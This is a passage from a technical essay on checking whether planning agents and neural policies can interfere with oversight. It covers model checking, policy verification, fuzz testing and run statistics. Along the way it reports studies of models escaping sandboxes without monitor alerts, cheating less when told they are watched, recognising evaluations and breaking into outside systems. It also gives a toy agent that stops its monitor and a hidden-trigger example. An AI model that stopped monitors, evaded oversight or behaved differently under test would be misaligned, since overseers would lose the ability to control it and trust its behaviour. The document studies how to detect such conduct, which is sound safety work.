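¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

F means "at some point in the run", so a counterexample to this formula is a run that both breaks p and reaches g. They add "the goal is not yet true" to every action's preconditions, so that each run ends when it reaches the goal. For the planner MIPS-XXL, they extend the model with a small state machine that records any violation, and have it search for a plan that reaches the goal with a violation recorded. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for that goal.

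The test case was the cave-diving problem. When the goal included only the photograph, not the return to the surface, both tools found a plan that leaves the diver in the cave without oxygen. With the full goal but without the extra precondition, Spin found a plan in which the diver finishes the job, surfaces, goes back in and drowns. With both the full goal and the extra precondition, neither tool found an unsafe plan.

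Shrinah and Eder count the stranded diver as a false alarm because a proper goal always includes the diver's return. But if a user forgot to include the return, the planner could produce a plan that strands the diver, so the result depends on the user writing out the full goal.

Another problem is that the check passes automatically if no plan can reach the goal, so Shrinah and Eder first confirm that the goal is achievable. Havelund and colleagues ran into this problem with a small example of a rover that drills, recharges and transmits its results. After fixing one error, they found that the rover could no longer transmit. It needed 70 units of power to drill and 30 to transmit, and had to keep 10 in reserve, but it started with 75 and could gain only 25. Because no plan ended in a transmission, any safety property would have held for all such plans.

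Shrinah and Eder also measured how much searching their method required on artificial models with about a million states. One model had four counters that ran from 0 to 31, and the goal was to bring a particular counter to 14. If the error lay before 14, their method visited more states than an ordinary check because it had to continue from the error to the goal. If the error lay beyond 14, their method had to search every state it could reach to confirm that no valid counterexample existed, while an ordinary check stopped at the error.

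In a model with no error, Spin visited fewer states with the new method because runs ended at the goal. MIPS-XXL visited more states with the new method once the goal was more than three steps away, because the added state machine made the model larger. These experiments measure only search effort, so they do not show how often false alarms occur in real planning models.

### The maintenance agent under the same test

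In the original maintenance model, an ordinary check reports the plan "open, fetch, stop". Shrinah and Eder's definition excludes this plan for the goal "task done" because it does not finish the task. The result for longer plans depends on how the agent can do its work. The table compares the original model with two variants.

| Model | Plan that stops the monitor and finishes the task | Can the planner drop any actions? | Result under the definition |
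|---|---|---|---|
| Original | open, fetch, stop, work | Yes, "open, work" is enough | Pass |
| Work also needs the monitor off | open, fetch, stop, work | No | Fail |
| A new action, quick, finishes the task if the window is open and the monitor is off | open, fetch, stop, quick | No | Fail |

In the last model, the agent can still use the plan "open, work", which leaves the monitor running. The check fails anyway because a planner that avoids redundancy could return "open, fetch, stop, quick", which is longer but has no needless actions. If the engineer knows that the planner always returns a shortest plan, the check is too strict.

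The method for Spin prevents actions after the goal but not needless actions before it. On the original model, Spin would still find "open, fetch, stop, work", although the definition excludes it. The engineer would then have to test the plan for redundancy separately. A plan of four actions has only fourteen nonempty shorter versions to try, but a plan of forty has about a trillion. The MIPS-XXL version, as Shrinah and Eder describe it, lacks the extra precondition, so it could also return "open, work, fetch, stop".

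Because of this strictness, if Spin finds no counterexample, the result covers every planner that stops on reaching its goal, even one that adds needless steps. However, Shrinah and Eder claim the result only for planners that never return redundant plans.

### When the planner or the goal changes

An engineer who relies on the definition itself needs a planner that never returns redundant plans. A planner that always returns a shortest plan qualifies, because deleting needless actions would give a shorter one. A planner that minimises cost may still return redundant plans if some actions have zero cost. For example, if fetch and stop cost nothing, "open, fetch, stop, work" costs the same as "open, work", and the planner may return either. Aspen looks for one good plan without exploring every possibility, and trained planners usually have no guarantee against needless steps.

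The definition also assumes that the planner pursues only the stated goal. If an attacker has added a second goal that monitoring would obstruct, stopping the monitor is no longer a needless step, so the result does not cover that planner.

When a planner writes out the whole plan before acting, the operator can avoid these assumptions by running each plan through the model and rejecting any that stops the monitor. This is quick, but a rejection leaves the agent without a plan. A signal between Earth and Mars can take up to twenty minutes, so a mission team has good reason to check before launch whether the planner can produce unsafe plans.

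A goal-constrained result holds for only one goal and one start state. Earth Observer 1 generates new goals in flight. When its software detects a flood or a fire in a new image, Aspen plans a more detailed follow-up, and a certificate for the previous goal does not cover the new plan.

Shrinah and Eder suggest repeating the check for every goal. They expect this to be feasible where there are few goals, since goals in practice mention few facts. In the maintenance model, a goal can require each of the four variables to be true or false, or leave it open, which gives 81 possible goals. Adding thirty independent services raises the number to about 17 quadrillion.

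The original maintenance model passes under the definition for every goal that does not require the monitor to be off. But if an administrator asks the agent to take the monitor down for an update, the shortest plan is "open, fetch, stop".

A new start state can have the same effect. Suppose the model includes the action "quick", "work" also needs free disk space, and the planner always returns a shortest plan. While there is space, the planner returns "open, work". Once the disk is full, the shortest remaining plan for the same goal is "open, fetch, stop, quick", which stops the monitor.

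One response is to check again during operation. *GRAVITAS*, a framework for autonomous systems, uses a model checker to plan and to reason about goals. It expresses conflicts between goals as properties that it can check while the system runs. The operator then has to wait for each result. On eight processors, the smaller Earth Observer 1 run took 89 seconds and the larger one took eight hours, and neither covered every state.

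The invariant for the repaired maintenance model does not need to be rechecked when the goal changes, because the proof does not depend on the goal. The proof also covers every start state in which the monitor is running and the agent has neither approval nor the key.

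## Experiments on learned policies

Planners such as Aspen run code that engineers wrote and can read. A trained policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training. The network scores each action in the current state, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. To prove that the agent never interferes with oversight, a checker must show that no interfering action scores highest in any state the agent can reach.

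Suppose training has produced the policy below for the original maintenance model, in which the agent needs no approval to take the key. Each variable counts as 1 when true and 0 when false.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| open | 2 − 3w |
| fetch | 0 |
| stop | 4k − 1 |
| work | 1 + w − 2t |
| close | w |

From the start state, the agent opens the window, does the work and closes the window. After that, it opens and closes the window forever. It passes through only four states, and the monitor runs in all of them. The model contains an interfering plan, but this policy never carries it out, even though `stop` gets the highest score in every state where the agent holds the key.

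### Single decisions and whole runs

Most tools for checking networks examine one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. For every sensor reading within a given margin of error, the network should score some other action above "forward". A tool can check this without a model of the robot's surroundings.

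Even one decision can be hard to check. Most of these experiments use networks of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. A solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 64 neurons each give 2¹²⁸ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so the faster tools calculate limits on what each layer can output and split the inputs into smaller regions when those limits are too loose.

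Checking decisions one at a time can flag a safe policy as unsafe. The maintenance network picks *stop* whenever the window is open and the agent holds the key, so a tool that examined those states would report a violation, although the agent never reaches them. Such a check can also miss an unsafe policy. If each *work* action adds to a log, and the monitor crashes when the disk is full, a network that keeps choosing *work* will eventually crash the monitor, and a rule against choosing *fetch* or *stop* would not catch this.

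Checking whole runs avoids both mistakes but requires a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues compiled a table of tools in which only three entries cover more than one step, and they found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods.

An invariant can reduce a check of whole runs to a check of single decisions. The condition "k is false and m is true" holds at the start, and only fetch could break it, because stop cannot run without the key. The engineer therefore only has to show that the network never scores fetch highest while the condition holds. When the window is shut, open scores highest. When the window is open, work scores highest if the task is unfinished, and close scores highest otherwise. The monitor therefore runs forever because of the network's scores, not because of an approval rule.

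### What the network could choose

Someone still has to find the invariant. Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced in 2022, finds one by grouping states according to whether chosen predicates are true. It allows a step from one group to another only if a solver finds a state in the first group that meets three conditions:

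- The action can run there.
- The action leads to a state in the second group.
- The network gives that action the highest score.

If no series of such steps leads from a start group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for runs of any length. Each solver query contains only one copy of the network, while bounded model checking needs one for every step. A ten-step bounded check of a network with 128 hidden neurons therefore involves 1,280 either-or choices.

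The queries are still slow, partly because the state variables are whole numbers. The program first lets the variables take fractional values so that it can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If there is no fractional solution, there is no whole-number one either. If Marabou returns a state with 2.5 packages on the truck, the program searches again, once with at most 2 packages and once with at least 3. Without these shortcuts, the method rarely finished.

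Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on four kinds of problem. A car had to avoid walls, a robot had to stack blocks without leaving too many on the table, a player had to keep the tiles of a sliding puzzle out of certain positions, and a truck had to cross a bridge without being overloaded. Each run had a limit of twelve hours and four gigabytes of memory.

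Explicit enumeration, which runs the network in every reachable state, checked each car policy in under a second but ran out of memory on everything else. Bounded model checking found car crashes within three steps. On the block problems, it found no failures in the four to six steps it could check. With the largest networks for the puzzle and the truck, it could not finish even a one-step check. Policy predicate abstraction proved block-stacking policies safe for runs of every length, and proved the puzzle policy safe from 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states. On the car problem, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state.

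With many predicates, checking a car or block policy sometimes took less time than checking the same model without a policy. The network rules out most actions, so the agent can reach fewer groups. A claim about one planner can therefore take less time to prove than a claim about the model, at least for networks this small.

### Errors about the environment and about the policy

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers chose the predicates by hand. A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice with abstraction refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. When a network chooses the actions, an abstract plan can be spurious either because some action in it cannot run (an environment error) or because every action can run but the network would choose a different one at some point (a policy error).

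To see both errors, suppose that further training raises the score of fetch in the maintenance network from 0 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. Refinement then takes three rounds:

| Predicates | Abstract plan | Result of replaying it |
|---|---|---|
| m | stop | Environment error: the window is shut and the agent has no key |
| m, w, k | open, fetch, stop | Policy error: after open, the network picks work |
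| m, w, k, t | open, work, fetch, stop | The agent stops the monitor |

In the second round, the agent could carry out the plan, but the network wouldn't choose it. The plan appears because the network chooses fetch in another state of the same group, where the task is already done. The program compares the two states, finds that they differ only in t, and adds t as a predicate. With the original scores, the second round would find no plan that stops the monitor, and the check would end there with a proof.

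Given enough time, this loop provably reaches the right answer in a finite model. The table shows what it achieved in twelve hours. In the block and puzzle problems, moves can fail, and each failure raises the cost of moving that piece. Only some of the networks take these costs into account.

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
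| 6 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 99 min |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 8.1 h | unfinished | unfinished |
| Puzzle, costs ignored | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | unfinished |
| 8 blocks, with costs | unsafe, 3 min | unfinished | unfinished |
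| Puzzle, with costs | unsafe, 2.2 h | unfinished | unfinished |
| Truck | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

The researchers also translated the same 27 problems for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. Its bounded model checking found all six unsafe policies, whose shortest failures took one to four steps. However, none of nuXmv's methods proved any policy safe, while policy predicate abstraction proved fourteen safe.

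The method seems to reach its limit at around 80 predicates. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to choose better predicates by working out which variables the network's decision depended on. This sometimes made the checks faster, but no version was best overall.

The agent in these proofs is also simpler than many real ones. If the network picks an action that isn't available, the run ends. In practice, programmers often make the agent take the best available action instead. For example, suppose the maintenance network, with its original scores, starts a session with the key in hand and the window shut. It picks stop, which needs an open window, so in the model the run ends with the monitor on. An agent with the fallback would open the window and then stop the monitor. Vinzent and colleagues note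 that covering this fallback would require much more complex queries.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies turn action scores into probabilities and sample an action from them, usually with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Every action then has some chance of being picked, so the agent may carry out any plan that exists in the model. With the maintenance network's original scores, the agent would carry out "open, fetch, stop" in its first three steps with probability 0.59 × 0.084 × 0.64, or about 3.2 percent. If the agent tries again after picking an action that cannot run, it will eventually stop the monitor with probability 1.

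*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows how much the risk of failure can depend on how an agent picks actions from its network's output. The experiment used a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the agent always took the network's most probable action, but 1 when it sampled actions according to the network's probabilities.

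The method runs the network in every state the agent can reach, combines its probabilities with those of the environment, and gives the result to a probabilistic model checker. It never looks inside the network, so it is limited by the number of states rather than the number of layers and neurons. Crazy Climber has 40,960 states and took 22 minutes. At that rate, the 4.3 billion reachable states of the repaired maintenance model with thirty services would take more than four years. Checking only one policy also saves no work when that policy chooses randomly, since in every test the random policy could reach as many states as the model contained without any policy.

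Enumeration is impossible when the variables are continuous, such as a car's speed. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case by calculating an upper limit on the probability of failure within k steps. If actions have fixed effects, the exact probability from a state s is

- 1 if s is unsafe,
- 0 if s is safe and k = 0,
- otherwise, the sum over all actions of the probability of picking the action times the probability of failure within k − 1 steps from the state it leads to.

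Since there are infinitely many states, the method groups them and computes a range for the probability of each action within a group. It then assumes the worst case that these ranges allow. If a range is too wide, the method splits the group.

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The researchers tried several ways of grouping states, with a limit of three hours per run:

| Problem | Steps | Upper limit on failure probability | Run time |
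|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, few start states | 20 | 0 | 1–2 min |
| Keep a ball bouncing, more start states | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30–111 min |
| Avoid hitting the car ahead | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29–176 min |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69–71 min |

These were typically the longest horizons the method could handle in the time allowed. For the car, 0.031 and 0.62 are both valid limits obtained from different groupings, so the higher figure comes from a coarse grouping, not a more dangerous policy. The lower figure still covers only seven steps. A policy can have a small probability of failure over a few steps and still be certain to fail eventually, as the maintenance network illustrates.

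*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the step limit for networks that always take their top action, but whose actions have partly random results. This creates a new kind of false alarm. Two unsafe plans might each have a probability of 0.3 but begin in different states of the same group. The abstraction adds these probabilities to get 0.6, although neither state has a failure probability above 0.3. Refinement then has to separate the two states. The method produced informative upper and lower bounds on the failure probability in probabilistic versions of the earlier benchmarks, while the general-purpose probabilistic model checkers that Vinzent and colleagues tried solved almost nothing.

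### Memory and unknown surroundings

All the methods tested assume that the policy's action depends only on the current state. A recurrent network also uses memory values carried forward from earlier steps, so it can act differently in the same server state. The checker must therefore work out which memory values a real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing methods tend to include impossible values too, which leads to false alarms. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that converts a recurrent network into a feedforward one for a fixed number of steps, but that method had trouble with larger problems.

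Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are also difficult to verify because they use operations that solvers for ReLU networks cannot represent exactly, and they take in histories of varying length. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem, along with failures that are rare or take a long time to develop.

Policy predicate abstraction also requires the network's weights and a formal model of the environment. An operator who rents a network from another company may have neither. Statistical model checking needs only the environment model, because it runs the network in simulation and counts failures, but its result is only an estimate.

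### Why a proof lapses after retraining

A proof about a network depends on its weights, because the weights appear in the solver's queries. Changing one constant in the maintenance network, the score of fetch, turned a safe policy into one that stops the monitor. The retrained agent still opens the window and does the work in its first two steps, so a test that ended when the task was done would not reveal the change.

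The engineer can keep the predicates from the old proof, since any choice of predicates gives a correct abstraction, but has to repeat the queries about the network. The maintenance network needs only one query, which checks whether fetch ever gets the highest score while k is false and m is true. This never happens with the original scores, but it does with the new ones. A failed check does not by itself prove that the new network is unsafe, because a different invariant might still work, but in this case the refinement produced an actual plan.

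For larger problems, repeating the proof can take too long. The largest puzzle network took 11.7 hours to verify, so an operator who retrained it every night might have a valid proof for only half of each day. Vinzent and colleagues note that changing the start states also requires a new check, even if the weights stay the same.

One response is to make networks that are easier to check. Jin, Tian and colleagues argue in *Trainify* that networks are hard to verify after ordinary training, and they combine training with verification and refinement. Their network's only input is the group that the current state belongs to, so it picks the same action for every state in the group. The checker can then run the network once per group without analysing its neurons. Each new round of training still needs a new check, but the check is simpler.

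Another response is a shield, a separate program that blocks any unsafe action the network selects. A proof about the shield, like one about the approval rule in the repaired maintenance model, remains valid after the network is retrained. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states.

### Adding search at run time

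In some agents, a network suggests actions, a search program simulates where they lead, and the agent acts on the result. Marzari and colleagues list no verification method designed for such agents. A proof about the network alone does not cover them, because the search can lead the agent to take a different action from the one the network would choose.

This example uses the maintenance network with its original scores and adds the action quick, which has a score of −2 and finishes the task if the window is open and the monitor is off. A full disk prevents work from running. An agent that takes the best available action opens and closes the window forever, and the monitor stays on. With a search program added, the agent first looks for a way to finish the task within a fixed number of steps and follows the network whenever the search finds nothing.

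The interfering plan "open, fetch, stop, quick" has four steps, but an agent that searches only three steps ahead can still find it. The search from the start state finds nothing, so the agent follows the network and opens the window. It then searches again and finds "fetch, stop, quick". An agent that searches two steps ahead never finds the plan. A proof for the two-step version is therefore correct, but it no longer holds if someone extends the search to three steps, even though the network is unchanged.

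In a small model, enumeration can still check such an agent by running the network and the search together in every reachable state. This works as long as the search always gives the same answer in the same state. If the search stops at a time limit, it may give different answers on a busy machine and an idle one, and the checker has to allow for all of them.

Solver-based methods face a larger obstacle when the search uses the network to score simulated states, because a query about one decision may then need a copy of the network for each state. The same growth in query size became a problem for bounded model checking after a few steps, even with only one copy per step. The repaired model needs no such queries because its invariant covers every planner.

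## Searching for counterexamples and finding none

The networks in the last section that solvers proved safe had at most 128 hidden neurons. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving policy with 1.5 million weights. For a policy that large, engineers usually run the agent many times in a simulator and look for a run that goes wrong. This doesn't require the network's weights or a formal model of the environment. One run in which the agent stops the monitor shows that it can interfere with oversight. A search that finds no such run shows only that the agent didn't stop the monitor in the runs tested.

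### Random and directed search

In the original maintenance model, suppose a tester picks at random among the actions that can run. Only the open action can run first. Fetch is then one of four available actions, and after fetch, stop is one of five. A random three-step run therefore stops the monitor with probability 1/20, and sixty such runs have about a 95 percent chance of including the interfering plan.

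Directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Suppose stop also needs a six-digit code. A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the server shows which digits are correct, a directed search can find the code in at most sixty tries by working on one digit at a time. If the server reports only "right" or "wrong", the search has nothing to guide it and does no better than trying codes in order. A failed directed search is therefore weak evidence that the planner can't reach interference when the steps before it look like ordinary work.

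Fuzzing is a common form of directed search. The program keeps a pool of starting situations, changes them slightly and runs the agent again. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe a fuzzer that adds a changed situation to the pool if the agent earns a lower reward from it or passes through unfamiliar states. Other programs use genetic algorithms, which combine parts of old runs into new ones. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one such method combines runs without running the policy, so the tester must check afterwards that the policy would really behave as the new run shows.

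Testers also have to decide which failures count. Researchers who test policies for planning problems look for avoidable failures, because no agent could succeed from some starting situations. One method runs the policy on a problem and then on an easier version of it. If the policy solves the original but fails the easier version, it has a bug. Kang and colleagues instead count a crash only if a second, more reliable policy completes the task from the same start.

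That rule makes sense for crashes but could make a tester miss interference. In the earlier example, the maintenance agent with a full disk can finish its task only by stopping the monitor. No safe policy can complete the task from that start, so the tester would discard the run as unfair to the agent. A test for interference should keep the run, because an agent can always leave the task unfinished.

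### What N clean runs establish

Suppose each run independently ends in interference with probability p. The probability that N runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If the true failure rate were above about 3/N, a tester would see N runs without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after N clean runs. To exclude a rate of one in a million at that confidence level, a tester needs about three million clean runs. At a minute each, they would take one machine 5.7 years, or a thousand machines about two days.

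If one of the N runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N. If the engineer then retrains the agent to remove the fault, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

A low rate may still be too high for a widely used agent. At a rate of one in a million, ten million sessions would produce about ten cases of interference. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one case in deployment is below 1 percent, the tester needs about 300 clean runs for every deployed session. An agent that interferes once in a trillion runs, like the coin-tossing one that defeats the "decidable island", would pass almost any test.

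The rule also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. Three million runs of a deterministic agent from the same start all give the same result, so they count as one sample. A fuzzer's runs don't qualify either, because the fuzzer chooses each one based on earlier ones. If it finds no failures, that puts no numerical limit on the failure rate.

Deployment may also differ from the tests. Suppose every test begins with free disk space, but in deployment the disk is full in one session out of a thousand. An agent that stops the monitor whenever the disk is full could pass three million tests and then interfere a thousand times more often than the limit allows.

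The gap is wider when an adversary chooses the requests. Suppose the agent stops the monitor whenever a maintenance request contains one particular 20-digit number. Three million random requests will almost certainly not include it, and the limit of one in a million is correct for random requests. But someone who knows the number can make the agent interfere every time. To be safe against an adversary, the agent must have no such input, and a limit on the failure rate does not rule one out.

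Finally, the tester has to notice failures. If an automated monitor catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) describes an experiment in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked language models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64 percent of runs, but it escaped without an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. A log without alerts from such a monitor would be poor evidence that nothing happened.

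### Whether a larger search finds more

Kang and colleagues ran six search methods for twelve hours each on the same policies. The table shows results for a two-legged robot, averaged over five repetitions. A crash means the robot falls within 300 steps.

| Method | Tests run | Distinct crashes | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3% |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8% |
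| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6% |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0% |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3% |

QDFuzz had the highest crash rate per test, but random testing found more crashes because it ran more than three times as many tests. The gap between the top and bottom of the table affects how to interpret a search that finds nothing. If crashes had been a thousand times rarer for every method, MDPFuzz would still have found about twelve in twelve hours, while SeqDivFuzz would have had a 90% chance of finding none.

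Kang and colleagues also compared the starting situations that led to crashes and found extremely little overlap between methods. In a driving simulator, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, 291 on average, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour. G-Model found 188, in about ten groups. Repeating a search with different random numbers also changed the results. In the driving simulator, the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was 55 percent of its average.

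These results bear on the computation claim, that a planner with a given amount of computing power would not find an interfering plan. If two programs given equal time find mostly different failures, a tester's unsuccessful search is weak evidence that an agent searching in another way would also find nothing, even if the tester has more computing power. The policies in these experiments were fairly easy to break, with failure rates between 1.1 and 7.2 percent under random testing, so the results don't show how the methods compare on much rarer failures.

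Mazouni and Gotlieb compared two fuzzers with random testing on seven problems, with 5,000 tests each. The fuzzers found more failures on six. They did no better than random testing on the hardest problem, a simulated Moon landing where the policy failed about 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers then tried four million evenly spaced starting points for the landing and found that the failures were clustered. Clustering should help a directed search, because a starting point near one failure is likely to lead to another.

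They also found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz program. On one problem, it filled its pool with the final states of runs instead of their initial states. On another, about a fifth of its changes to the initial state left it the same. The program still found failures, so its users had no obvious reason to suspect it. Had it found none, they might have concluded that the policy was good. A tester can guard against this by planting a known fault and checking that the search finds it.

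In an older example, from the game of Go, a search found weaknesses that extensive experience had not. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Human experts learned to use the same strategy.

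Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained the program on positions from the known attack, alternated between new attacks and retraining, and changed the network's design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. An engineer who had tested only against the old attacks would have thought the problem was solved.

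Language models have similarly become harder to break, but they can still be broken. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The experts still found some way around the rules of every system they tested. An expert with only one hour would probably have found a general way around the older model's rules but not the newer one's.

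Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of past agent transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter that passed 9.2 million to a language model for review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

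Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method. The relevant incident rate is the one among runs with internet access, because an agent without access cannot break into an outside system. The filter flagged fewer than one transcript in fifty as showing signs of access, so that rate could be far higher than the roughly one in 160 million obtained by dividing three incidents by all 481 million runs.

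### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each run by measuring how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They can calculate the probability of a specific answer from the model's own word probabilities, without waiting for that answer to occur. This lets them measure a probability as low as one in a million, even though the query would look harmless in an ordinary test.

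The researchers then ask how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Write that probability as 10 to the power −x. Their fitted law has x shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has x = 6 and the worst of 1,000 has x = 4. The factor is 2/3, so the law gives:

| Queries | x | Highest probability of the behaviour |
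|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The law comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest values in the test, so one unusual query can shift the forecast considerably.

They tried the method on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from four models. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about fifty, so the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, which makes such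 large factors more likely. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Another experiment comes closer to interference with oversight. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. They forecast the highest probability of the unwanted choice. Where no job description in the test had raised that probability above one half, the forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for a simpler method. They warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

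Small probabilities can also add up across many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the risk from unseen queries. If a fraction q of queries have a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, or 7,725 in total, with 30 percent for fitting and 70 percent to represent deployment. The forecast therefore covered little more than twice as many queries as were used for fitting, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for up to a thousand times as many. Even a thousandfold increase falls short of real use, since large services handle billions of queries a day.

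Both methods work only if failures become gradually more likely as a tester tries more queries. The agent with the 20-digit trigger violates this condition, because its probability of interference can be negligible for every request except those that contain the number. In that case, the law would predict continued safety. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt to the model, or deployments where the mix of queries changes.

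### Agents that suspect a test

A language-model agent can also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in deployment. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's account, in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

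Suppose, as the worst case, that an agent never interferes when it considers that it may be in a test. Then only 4 percent of the runs are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Of three million clean runs, only 120,000 count, and the upper limit rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. With 3,000 clean runs, a more realistic number for an agent with long tasks, the limit rises from 0.1 percent to 2.5 percent. These figures also assume that the agent had no suspicion in the 4 percent of runs that count. If it sometimes recognises a test without writing so, the tester cannot know how many runs count.

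A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit, which used tools that examine a model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts. The figure for three other recent models was 32 to 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

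In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A tester who saw only the labelled runs of Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

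Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The size and even the direction of the gap may therefore depend on what the agent thinks the test is about, so a tester cannot assume that agents behave better under test and add a safety margin to compensate.

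The solver-based proofs about small networks avoid this problem because they cover every input the model allows, whether or not it looks like a test. Someone who can only run the agent has to make the test closely resemble real use, or compare test results with records from deployment, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

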